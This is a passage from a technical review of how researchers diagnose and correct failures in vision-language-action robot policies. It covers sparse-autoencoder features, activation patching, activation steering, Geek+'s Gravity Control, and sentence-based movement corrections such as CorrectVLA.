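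The main problem was that the concepts don't distinguish some failures. On the stove task, for example, features for holding the lid were briefly active in runs where the hand never grasped it, so MIND confused a lid that the robot never picked up with one that it failed to place. The language model mattered less. Its answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement in OpenVLA's runs matched the record 85 to 89 per cent of the time, and a fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well at naming the type of failure (16 of 48). A developer could use the ranked list of concepts as a lead, but should not choose a repair from the type of failure alone.

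### Do the features describe skills or particular recordings?

MIND needs features that keep their meaning from one run to the next, but eight months earlier Swann and colleagues had concluded that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA are tied to particular training recordings. These memorised features typically stay active for much of a run, but only in one or two scenes. A general feature, such as one for grasping, typically activates in short bursts across many runs.

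They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand, fitted a classifier to them, and applied it to thousands more. In layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, after training on LIBERO, it classified 98.4 per cent of features as memorised. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6 per cent across five layers. For a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots, it was 89.2 per cent across four layers. More varied training data seems to produce more general features, but the comparison is rough because the DROID figure comes from a separate classifier.

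The classifier probably undercounts general features. For LIBERO it computes

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,n + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $n$ is how many times the feature switches on per run, $c$ the share of runs in which it appears, $a$ its average strength and $r$ the relative length of time it stays on. One feature marks the arm's starting position and appears in 73 per cent of runs, whatever the task. It switches on once per run, so its probability of being general comes out at 27 per cent and the classifier calls it memorised. Even if it appeared in every run, the result would be only about 37 per cent. Anything that happens once per run is therefore very unlikely to count as general. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also describe a DROID feature for grasping lids, which came on in 116 of the 135 runs with "lid" in the instruction but which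 the classifier called memorised because few runs involve lids.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the finding on other grounds. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder, and people named the features without testing the names on new runs. Ahmed and colleagues argue that an autoencoder finds many general features when it is trained on each token separately and the feature names must pass a test.

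Swann and colleagues had tried something closer to this, with autoencoders for separate tokens. These were harder to interpret and had fewer than ten general features per layer. But the researchers still averaged all the patches of each camera image, and they suspected that they had too little data.

The two sets of results conflict less than the argument suggests. In one of MIND's OpenVLA autoencoders, at most 59 of the 16,384 features kept a name in new starting arrangements, excluding features for objects in image patches. That is under 0.4 per cent, about the same as the share that Swann and colleagues classed as general in OpenVLA. The share with names was about 12 per cent for π0.5, but this was counted before the test on new runs. An unnamed feature isn't necessarily memorised, since MIND can only use names from its list. A few dozen reliable features can be enough to build a monitor,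 even if most of the others are tied to single recordings.

### What averaging removes

Grant and colleagues directly tested the effect of averaging by replacing a running policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how often the robot still succeeded. One type of autoencoder reconstructed each token's activations separately, while the other reconstructed the average over the tokens and wrote the same result to every position.

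| Model | Unaltered | Each token separately | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (movement network) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

For π0.5, success fell to 3.3 per cent even though the averaged autoencoder's reconstruction error was at most 5 per cent of the variance. The action expert processes 50 tokens at once, one for each movement in the chunk. Suppose a number is 0 for the first 40 movements and 1 for the last ten, when the gripper should close. The average is 0.2, which an autoencoder can reproduce perfectly, but averaging has removed the information about when to close the gripper. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features contain what the policy needs.

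The loss also depends on the model and on how the reconstruction is put back into it. The averaging barely affected SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million weights, and it improved X-VLA's performance. OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when Grant and colleagues kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct.

These results give some support to MIND's reply. Swann and colleagues found that 98.4 per cent of features in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone were memorised. In the same backbone, averaged reconstructions at any layer from 0 to 12 left the robot with no successes on one group of LIBERO tasks. Averaging there removes something the policy needs, but the test doesn't show whether the missing part is any more general.

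### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues also looked for memorised movements without using features. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied them back into the action expert at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated runs, the robot's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the new one. When they copied in random activations of the same size instead, the match was no better than chance.

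They repeated this on a real arm. When they injected activations from stacking blocks, the arm tried to stack blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm followed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs. They then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, even when there was nothing there to grasp.

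Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why these policies fail when an object moves. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from its numbers. They replaced the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, after which the network does little more than output the movement, so the new camera image could barely affect the result. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from the recording, which made the replay match it even more closely. The result does show that those layers specify a path to a particular place. The stronger evidence that policies memorise positions is still how they behave when someone moves the object without altering the network.

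### Where does the instruction take effect?

A robot may also fail because it ignores its instructions. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 relies on the instruction most when the scene leaves the goal open. With an empty instruction, its success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on LIBERO tasks where the same scene allows several goals, and from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on tasks that vary the object.

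In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) traced where the instruction's words take effect in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's model. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO by swapping in synonyms or broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects that were not in the scene, or removing the text.

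To find the layers that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the policy with the original instruction and saved its activations, then ran it with the altered one and copied the saved activations into a single layer $\ell$. The effect of that layer is

$$E_\ell = M(\text{altered run, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

where $M$ is the error in predicting the demonstrator's movement. If restoring one layer changes the error a lot, the altered words were affecting the movement through that layer.

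GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but weakly to instructions that named absent objects. The weak reaction fits the OpenVLA-OFT tests in which the arm reached for the soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, where the action expert takes in information from the backbone. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and again in some later ones.

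The backbone also processes the instruction in its early layers. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction, computed from the true instruction, to the activations at layer 2 of the backbone. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 when they added a random direction. They had found no such effect at layers 9 and 13.

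A developer looking for the layer behind a particular failure would probably want a faster method, because activation patching needs a separate run for every layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the error:

$$E_\ell \approx (a_\ell^{\text{original}} - a_\ell^{\text{altered}})^\top \nabla_{a_\ell} M$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$. For GR00T N1.7 the estimates matched the measured effects closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and for reversed directions the estimate at some layers even had the wrong sign. The shortcut that works on one model can therefore send a developer to the wrong layer of another.

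Wulff and Cangelosi measured all these effects on recordings, without running the robot, and always compared the prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy therefore gets a large error whether it correctly heads for the right plate or heads for neither. A strong reaction to "left" and "right" shows that the words affect the predicted movement, but only running the robot can show whether it goes to the correct plate.

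## Can behaviour be corrected by changing the network's internal activity?

If certain activations make a gripper close too early, a developer could try changing them while the robot is running, which is called steering. Steering doesn't change the policy's weights, so it requires no demonstrations or retraining, and the developer can switch it off if it makes things worse. It is hard to find a change that has the intended effect on the movement without affecting anything else.

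### Switching on a unit with a key

An early version of the idea dates from 2022. Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, took it from neuroscience, where researchers had evoked particular body movements by electrically stimulating parts of a primate's motor cortex. Li and colleagues looked for single units (one number in one layer) that would do the same in small driving and walking policies:

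1. They ran the policy for five episodes and recorded every unit, along with quantities such as speed and turning rate.
2. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly it varies at each frequency over time. The unit whose spectrogram came closest to that of the speed became the speed unit.
3. They measured the average phase difference $p$ between the unit and the speed, and computed $\rho = 1 - 2|p|/\pi$. This is 1 if the two rise and fall together and −1 if one rises while the other falls.
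4. When a person pressed the key for "faster", the program replaced the unit's output with $c\rho$. They usually chose the strength $c$ by trying several values.

They trained a simulated car in light traffic and tested it on 20 maps with more cars, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. One of their policies reached its destination in 75 per cent of runs on its own, and in 95 per cent when a person could press keys to change the activity of units in the network. Collisions fell from 3.37 to 0.05 per run. People who drove the whole way themselves also reached the destination in 95 per cent of runs, but had to act on about 406 time steps per run, compared with fewer than three for people using the keys. The person still had to judge when to swerve, but controlling the units let them act on that judgement with far fewer interventions.

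These networks were far smaller than a VLA. The main driving policy had two layers of 256 units, and its inputs were measurements such as speed and distance to the roadside rather than camera images. All the tests were in simulation.

### Value vectors that read as words

Häon and colleagues brought steering to VLAs by using what the backbone had learned from text. Each layer of the backbone contains a feed-forward part, whose output is a weighted sum:

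$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly unit $i$ responds to it, and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers called a value vector. The model's last step turns activations into word probabilities. Value vectors have the same format as those activations, so applying the last step to a value vector shows which words it favours. For one vector in π0's original vision-language model, these words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

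Häon and colleagues collected vectors whose words suggested "fast", "slow" or "up" into groups of 10 or 20. While the robot worked, they overrode the responses of the units in a group $S$:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting a unit's activation to $c = 10$ when it would have been 0.5 adds 9.5 times that unit's value vector to the layer's output. The method needs no training data, unlike a sparse autoencoder, because the value vectors are part of the weights.

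On ten long LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.7 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 148.5 per cent further in the most extreme setting. This is good evidence that the groups affect movement, since robot training didn't label which movements count as fast. The result doesn't show that the robot did its tasks any better.

The study also tested a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST. The demonstrations used to adapt the policy to this arm included high and low carries in one task and fast and slow movements in the other, but the instructions didn't mention the difference. Over ten runs per setting, intervening on the "low" group of value vectors produced the lowest carries, and intervening on the "slow" group produced the slowest movements. Both interventions had more effect than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction, while intervening on random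 value vectors had little effect. But the "high" and "fast" groups gave about the same results as no intervention, possibly because the policy's normal movement was already high and fast.

The speed test was also limited because the arm carried out only the unaltered policy's movements, while a computer recorded what the steered versions would have done at each step. A robot that slowed down would soon receive different images, and the test could not show how the policy would respond to them.

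Later attempts to use value vectors had mixed results. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a real arm running π0.5 towards red or yellow chips by strengthening vectors associated with each colour. The arm did not consistently go to the right colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Häon and colleagues had warned that a group of vectors chosen by its words can mix behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

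### Computing the smallest sufficient change

Another weakness of the override is that it sets the units to the same value whatever the robot is doing. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead make the change depend on the current activations. They also distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. They use "feature" more broadly than the last section did, to mean any measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts a bowl.

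- A feature is **observable** at a layer if a single rule can compute its value from that layer's activations for every input.
- A feature is **controllable** to a target range at a layer if a single rule for changing the activations brings the feature into that range for every input.

Neither property holds perfectly in practice, so each rule is measured by how often it succeeds. A feature can have one property without the other. For example, the arm's current position is easy to read from the activations, but altering them can at most change where the policy sends the arm next. Across four VLAs, linear rules recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, but did much worse at predicting the movement the policy was about to make.

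To steer, they average a layer's activations over all tokens to get $x$ and estimate the feature as $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$, where $W$ and $b$ come from labelled runs. If the estimate is above the allowed maximum $\xi_{\max}$, they add

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

If the estimate is below the minimum, the method uses $\xi_{\min}$ in the same formula, and if it is within the range, the method changes nothing. Suppose a layer has two activations, the weights for estimating lift from them are $W = (3, 4)$, and the estimated lift is 15 cm where the limit is 10 cm. Then $u = -5 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, and adding it to the activations lowers the estimate by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$ cm. This is the smallest change that does so, because adding any component at right angles to $W$ would alter the activations further without affecting the estimate.

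The program adds $u$ to every token. If it changed only one of 100 tokens, it would have to add $100u$ to that token to shift the average by the same amount, and the total squared change would be 100 times as large. Grant and colleagues found that the robot failed when they replaced π0.5's tokens with an average, but adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between them.

The formula guarantees only that the estimate ends up in range, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested whether the behaviour does too. They ran π0.5 in simulation (100 runs per method) and on a real arm (50 runs per method and task). The table gives the share of runs with the preferred behaviour.

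| Preferred behaviour | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

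These are large improvements for a method that adds about 1 per cent to the computing time. But the unaltered policy already showed the preferred behaviour in some runs of every task, and the method made it more common. The rule for the mug came from the 50 unaltered runs, in seven of which the robot grasped the handle. If it had never done so, there would have been no examples for computing $W$. On the real arm, a run counted as successful if the robot handled the object it had chosen, so the tests don't show that it could finish loading the blender or the oven.

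The team also made the simulated arm lift objects less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm while carrying them. Their method did this far more reliably than rewording the instruction, but so did a program that limited the movement commands after the policy produced them. For the higher lift, the program had to start correcting 4 cm early because the arm can rise only a limited distance in one step. A developer who wants to correct something as simple as height may not need to change the activations.

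### Features that matter but don't steer

A name can be a poor guide to the effect of changing the activations behind it, as the value vectors for red and yellow showed. Jin and colleagues also tried choosing features by when they became active rather than by name.

Their program reduces the gripper's path to a few key moments, such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. A typical run has four to seven. It groups similar moments across runs of a task using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. It then scores every feature of a sparse autoencoder by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls around those moments. To test a high-scoring feature, the researchers rescale it in every step of a run:

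$$h' = h + (s - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

where $h$ is the activations, $z_i$ the feature's current strength, $d_i$ its direction and $s$ the scale. With $s = 0$ the feature disappears, with $s = 1$ nothing changes, and with $s = 1.5$ it is half as strong again. The table shows success rates on LIBERO after removing one feature at a time.

| Where the feature was | Unaltered | High-scoring feature removed | Random feature removed |
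|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

Timing was informative for OpenVLA, where removing features that were simply very active lowered success by only about four points. Timing hardly mattered in π0.5's action expert, where removing very active features also reduced success to almost nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret the π0.5 result as broad sensitivity to removing features, and see no sign that the features belonged to particular events.

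Both results show that the policies use these features, but repairing a robot requires a change that makes it succeed more often. The features also seem to serve many tasks. When the team suppressed features chosen for one task, OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. For π0.5, the falls were 24.0 and 26.9 points. A correction left on after the failing task could therefore make the robot worse at tasks it could already do.

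π0.5's backbone isn't as unresponsive as the table suggests. Removing 16 random features at once from its first layer cut success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 97.8 to 8.0 per cent, although the same test at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert reads from the backbone layer by layer, so a late change reaches little of it. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a more useful intervention in the early layers. Swapping the features of one word in the instruction, at layer 0 or 5, made the robot do the task from a different instruction. This gives a developer control over which task π0.5 attempts. It would not help a robot that is already reaching for the right bowl and closes its gripper too soon.

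Milder changes to the action expert can adjust a movement without ruining it. With one feature at 1.5 times its normal strength, the simulated arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and succeeded in all 30 runs. In another task, a second feature added 7.2 cm to the lift, and all 20 runs succeeded. However, the first feature came from a random sample included for comparison, so the scoring method had not found it. Another feature, which the scoring method did select, added only 0.9 cm at 1.5 times its normal strength and 0.6 cm at twice. It also failed to raise the bowl when the robot had an unrelated instruction, so it seems to adjust a lift that is already under way.

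The useful range of strengths is narrow. When Jin and colleagues weakened a feature in the action expert, a small change in $s$ reduced success from normal to almost zero. They restricted the range on their real arm because a badly chosen strength could cause large, sudden movements near people. Within that range, suppressing a feature in the last layer moved the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction, but they couldn't reliably choose which colour it approached.

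### Gravity Control and the sideways bread

In October 2026 Geek+, a Chinese company that sells robots to warehouses, announced a system that tries to close the gap between naming and control. As described in ITBear's *颠覆传统重训模式！极智嘉发布 Gravity Control因果干预模型，自然语言直接纠偏* (2026), Gravity Control finds features with a sparse autoencoder, leaves the policy's weights frozen, and accepts a feature for steering only if it passes five tests in order:

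1. **Faithful:** it represents the policy's activations accurately.
2. **Motor-aligned:** it corresponds to a movement.
3. **Verified:** that correspondence generalises.
4. **Causal:** changing it changes the movement.
5. **Safe:** the robot stays under control when it acts on the changed movement.

To apply the causal test, the company strengthens or weakens a feature and measures the response in position, rotation and gripper opening. The movement must always change in the same direction, and a larger change to the feature must have a larger effect. A "specificity ratio" measures how far the effect is confined to the intended part of the movement. For example, a feature for grasp depth should not also twist the wrist. Features in the language layers often had names that suggested movement but failed the second or third test, and only features in the action expert passed all five. This agrees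 with Jin and colleagues' finding that single features have the most effect in the action expert. The specificity test addresses the problem that many of those effects are destructive.

An operator can correct the robot without knowing any of this. When the arm grasps too high, the operator tells it to grasp a little deeper and lower. A separate vision-language model looks up the request in a table of tested features and changes the matching feature while the policy runs. Another part of the system caps the size of the change so a strong correction doesn't send the arm off course.

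In the company's main example, the bread usually stood lengthwise in training but now lies sideways. The arm still recognises it and reaches for it, but narrowly misses. According to 新智元's *一块面包，就让全球机器人集体破防？* (2026), the corrections raised success from 5 to 95 per cent on this task, and from 17.5 to 87.5 per cent across all the unfamiliar situations tested on the real robot.

If the true effect is close to this size, it is the strongest evidence that steering can repair a policy, because the other VLA experiments mostly changed how a robot did something it could already do. But all the figures come from Geek+, which does not appear to have published a technical paper. Geek+ didn't give the number of trials in its announcement. A rate of exactly 17.5 per cent requires at least 40 trials, and with 40 the robot would have gone from 7 successes to 35.

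It also leaves out the comparisons that would show how much the features contribute. One would be to change a random feature by the same amount, which might do nothing, as in the UR5 experiment, or might shift the grasp enough to help. Another would be to have a program lower the gripper by a centimetre or two without using the activations, since adding corrections directly to a policy's actions is a serious alternative. The company's tests for choosing features are sensible whatever these comparisons would show, but outsiders can't yet check how many features pass them or how well the cap works.

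### Changing a movement and repairing a task

Suppose a developer has a feature that reliably delays the gripper's closing. If the arm stops short of the black bowl because the policy closes the gripper too early, the delay may be enough to fix the failure. But if the policy's estimate of the bowl's position is wrong, the gripper will close later in the same wrong place. Steering it 3 cm further forward would help only while the error stays at 3 cm. When someone moves the bowl, the same correction could push the gripper past it.

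So a steering method can work as intended without fixing the robot's failure at the task. In Li and colleagues' driving test and in Geek+'s account of the bread, a person watched the robot and diagnosed the problem. According to the 新智元 report, Gravity Control corrects skills the robot already has but can't teach it new ones.

The effect of changing a feature also depends on when in the run it is changed. Jin and colleagues removed an important feature from π0.5's action expert for different parts of a run, using starting arrangements from which the unaltered policy succeeded. Success averaged 16.7 per cent when the feature was missing throughout, 58.3 per cent when it was missing for 30 steps earlier in the run, and 71.1 per cent when it was missing for the last 30. A correction meant for the grasp may need to stop before the robot starts to carry the object.

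### What steering requires

To change a network's internal activity, a developer needs its weights and the ability to modify the program that runs them. For OpenVLA, Häon and colleagues attached a small function that overwrites activations as the network runs. For π0-FAST, they rewrote the feed-forward code to accept a list of units and a value. Someone who only sends camera images to a company's server and gets movements back can't make these changes unless the company provides a way to do so.

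Value vectors require nothing further, but Buurmeijer and colleagues' method also needs labelled runs for each feature. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 runs per task, then trained each autoencoder for a few hours on a data-centre processor. They had to find the features again for every new autoencoder. At most two of the five highest-scoring features matched between any two versions trained from different random starting values. Fine-tuning the policy may cause a similar problem, since Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks. After updating the policy, a developer would have to retest every steering correction before trusting it on a robot.

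## Which failures can a person fix with one sentence?

Someone who watches a robot arm miss a bowl can usually say what it should have done, such as reach further down or push harder. Gravity Control turns a remark like this into a change inside the network, so it needs access to the policy's activations. A program could instead add a small adjustment to the movement commands, which every robot policy outputs. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, CorrectVLA, and examines which failures such an adjustment could fix.

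### Four kinds of failure

Kwon and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Both policies had trained on 40 other LIBERO tasks, so the instructions were new to them, though the scenes were not. The 90 tasks use 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of these and π0.5 on 60. One annotator assigned each instruction with a failure to one of four groups.

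| Kind of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a relative phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object when the instruction names the right one directly | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little, too hard or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
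| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

A movement adjustment such as "further left" can fix only execution misalignment. It can't correct a policy's choice of object. For example, when asked for the middle bowl in a row of identical ones, the policies took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. To correct this, the person needs to say "the other bowl". A movement adjustment might bring the arm over the correct bowl, but the policy would probably still be aiming for the wrong one when the adjustment ended.

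The two policies have very similar shares, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one design, although both learned from the same 40 tasks. The distinction between the top two rows is partly a convention. A robot that takes a can when asked for milk counts as a perception failure, but it may have seen the milk and ignored the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did with the soup. This distinction doesn't affect the share for execution misalignment, because adjusting the movement can't fix either problem. But a second annotator might have disagreed about whether the robot was heading for the right target, which would change that share.

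### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose the gripper closes just above a bowl. A person watches the recording once and writes "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts the sentence into four items:

$$(z,\; -1,\; \text{more},\; [1.0,\, 2.0])$$

These are the vertical axis, the downward direction, a word for the size and a time window in seconds. The person doesn't have to give a number for the size, because the language model picks one from the range assigned to each word. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. Kwon and colleagues chose these ranges after a few trials in simulation, and other robots would need different ones.

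The program then adds a bias $\delta_t$ to the frozen policy's action $a_t$:

$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = w\,\phi(t)$$

Here $w$ is the signed size of the bias, and $\phi(t)$ rises linearly from 0 at the start of the window to 1, then falls back to 0 at the end. Suppose $w = -0.6$ and the peak comes at 1.5 seconds. If the policy's own vertical command is −0.2 then, the arm receives −0.8. At 1.25 seconds the program adds only −0.3, and outside the window it adds nothing. It leaves the policy's commands for sideways and forward movement, the three rotations and the gripper unchanged. A sentence with several parts produces several biases, which the program adds together. Most tasks needed one or two biases, and none needed more than five.

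Some arms take joint speeds as commands instead of gripper movements. For these, the program computes the joint speeds $\dot q = J^{\dagger}(q)\,\dot x$, where $\dot x$ is the requested gripper velocity and $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to gripper velocity in the current pose $q$. Its pseudoinverse $J^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest joint speeds that produce the requested movement.

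When the window closes, the policy takes new camera images and continues alone. The adjustment therefore only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can complete the task. In one simulated task, π0.5 got stuck at the top drawer while putting a bowl away and stayed there until the 13.3-second time limit. Half a second of extra downward movement at the start was enough for it to finish.

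The program reuses the same sentence on later attempts at the task. Like a fixed steering correction, this helps only if the error is roughly the same size and happens at roughly the same point in each attempt.

### How many failures did it fix?

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues wrote one sentence per task for π0.5 and reran that task's failed attempts with the sentence added. On tasks from π0.5's training set, 65 of 139 failed attempts then succeeded, raising the success rate from 93.1 to 96.3 per cent. On LIBERO-90, 33 of 328 succeeded, raising the rate from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent.

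The second result is low partly because most of those failures were not execution misalignment, the kind the method can correct. The 13 instructions labelled as execution misalignment accounted for 64 of the 328 failures, so even perfect corrections for all 13 would have recovered only about a fifth of the failures. Only four of the 13 had corrections. The method worked best on failures that repeated. It fixed nine of ten failures involving the bowl and the top drawer, but did worst on closing the top drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

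The team also tested π0.5 on a real xArm7 arm after moving the arm's base. Before the move, π0.5 had scored 95.0 per cent on picking up and placing objects.

| Task after the base moved | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (two set-ups) | 10/30 in each | 30/30 in each |
| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Fold a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stack boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

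Each set of 30 consisted of three runs of ten trials. With the familiar object, the uncorrected arm did well only in the run where the object lay within the area its training data covered. In the other runs it succeeded at most twice in ten trials, and it missed the grasp in much the same way each time. The person took 40 to 80 seconds to write a correction for a failing run, and the program reused that correction for all ten trials. With the shirt and the boxes, the policy completed at most one step, so there was no nearly correct movement to adjust.

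This is the best evidence for the method, because the uncorrected arm failed so consistently that luck can't explain ten successes out of ten. But the researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and knew how the program would interpret "slightly" and "more", so other users might need more attempts. The researchers also didn't compare the sentence with a constant offset to the arm's movements, an obvious fix to try after someone moves the base.

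### A correction can break successful attempts

An operator may not want to wait for a failure and then reset the scene. If the program applies the correction to every attempt, the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, $\rho$ is the share of those failures that it fixes, and $\beta$ is the share of successes that it breaks.

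Kwon and colleagues measured all three for a simulated task in which π0.5 puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. The correction moved the gripper slightly forward and down for a fifth of a second. Without it, 9 of 50 attempts failed. With it, five of those nine succeeded, but 8 of the 41 successful attempts failed:

$$\Delta = 0.18 \times \tfrac{5}{9} - 0.82 \times \tfrac{8}{41} = 0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$$

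The robot's successes fell from 41 to 38. The other simulation results could not show such a drop, because the team replayed those corrections only after failures. If a policy already succeeds most of the time, corrections that turn even a small share of its successes into failures can cancel the gain.

Luck may account for much of the microwave result, since π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random. If every attempt had the same 82 per cent chance of success, rerunning all 50 without a correction would turn about seven failures into successes and about seven successes into failures. Kwon and colleagues didn't measure retries without a correction, so nobody knows how many of the simulated recoveries would have happened anyway.

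### Can a language model replace the person?

GPT-5 mini also watched the recordings of the simulated failures and wrote its own corrections in the same four-part form. It had up to ten attempts at each failure and recovered none of them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model lacked a person's sense of how large the miss was and when it happened.

It is hard to tell why none of the model's ten corrections worked. If some failures disappear by chance, a few of the ten attempts should have succeeded even if the corrections did nothing, so the model's corrections were probably making things worse. If failures almost never disappear by chance, the model's corrections may simply have been useless, and luck explains little of what the human corrections achieved. The team tested only one small model with a simple prompt. They also cite early tests of the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, which often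 understood a robot's task but got lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections wrong.

The adjustment can also come from earlier successes. In *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) match the current attempt to a recorded success and use that recording to adjust the slower part of the frozen policy's movement, without changing the gripper decisions.

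### Choosing a better instruction

In the study by Kwon and colleagues, the robot misunderstood about half of the failing instructions, and for these, changing the words makes more sense than changing the movement. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a vision-language model to give a frozen π0.5 new instructions as it worked. The vision-language model first learned to describe what the robot was doing at each moment in recorded runs. A language model then wrote 16 variations of each sequence of instructions. The researchers ran the robot with all of them and trained the vision-language model further on the sequences that raised the success rate most.

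In one test on a real arm, a person took a green cube out of the blue bin after the robot had put it there. With the original instruction, π0.5 picked the cube up again but put it in the orange bin. The trained model detected that the cube had moved and generated an instruction to put it in the blue bin, which the robot did.

Rewording an instruction can also do harm, so Jeong and colleagues added a predictor that estimates from the first camera images how much rewording will help. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot keeps its original instruction. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, the method also used for failure monitors, but used cases where rewording had lowered the success rate and allowed the system to reword in 10 per cent of them. In simulation, calibration reduced the share of cases in which the system reworded despite the harm from 38.9 to 9.3 per cent.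 Overall success was 70.9 per cent when the system always reworded, 75.0 per cent with an uncalibrated threshold and 76.0 per cent with the calibrated one. A similar predictor might help CorrectVLA avoid harmful corrections in the microwave task, though it would need examples of such corrections.

Finding good wording took many trial runs, so the search is a form of training, even though the robot policy's weights stay fixed. No wording will work if the policy doesn't respond to its instructions or lacks the skill, such as when a robot that has learned only to pick up and place objects has to pour from a cup.

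### Picking among the policy's own movements

Since many policies start from random noise, a program can draw several action chunks for the same image and execute the best one. If each chunk independently has a chance $q$ of being good, the chance that at least one of $N$ is good is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.2$, this chance is 67 per cent for five chunks and 83 per cent for eight. If the policy never generates a good movement, the chance is zero however many chunks the program draws.

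Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, had a vision-language model draw the gripper's intended path on the first camera image. At each decision, a program chose whichever of five sampled action chunks stayed closest to the path. Success rose by an average of 12.6 per cent in simulation and 35 per cent on real robots. Sampling more than eight chunks added little. The path doesn't change during the attempt, so it could mislead the robot if someone moved the object.

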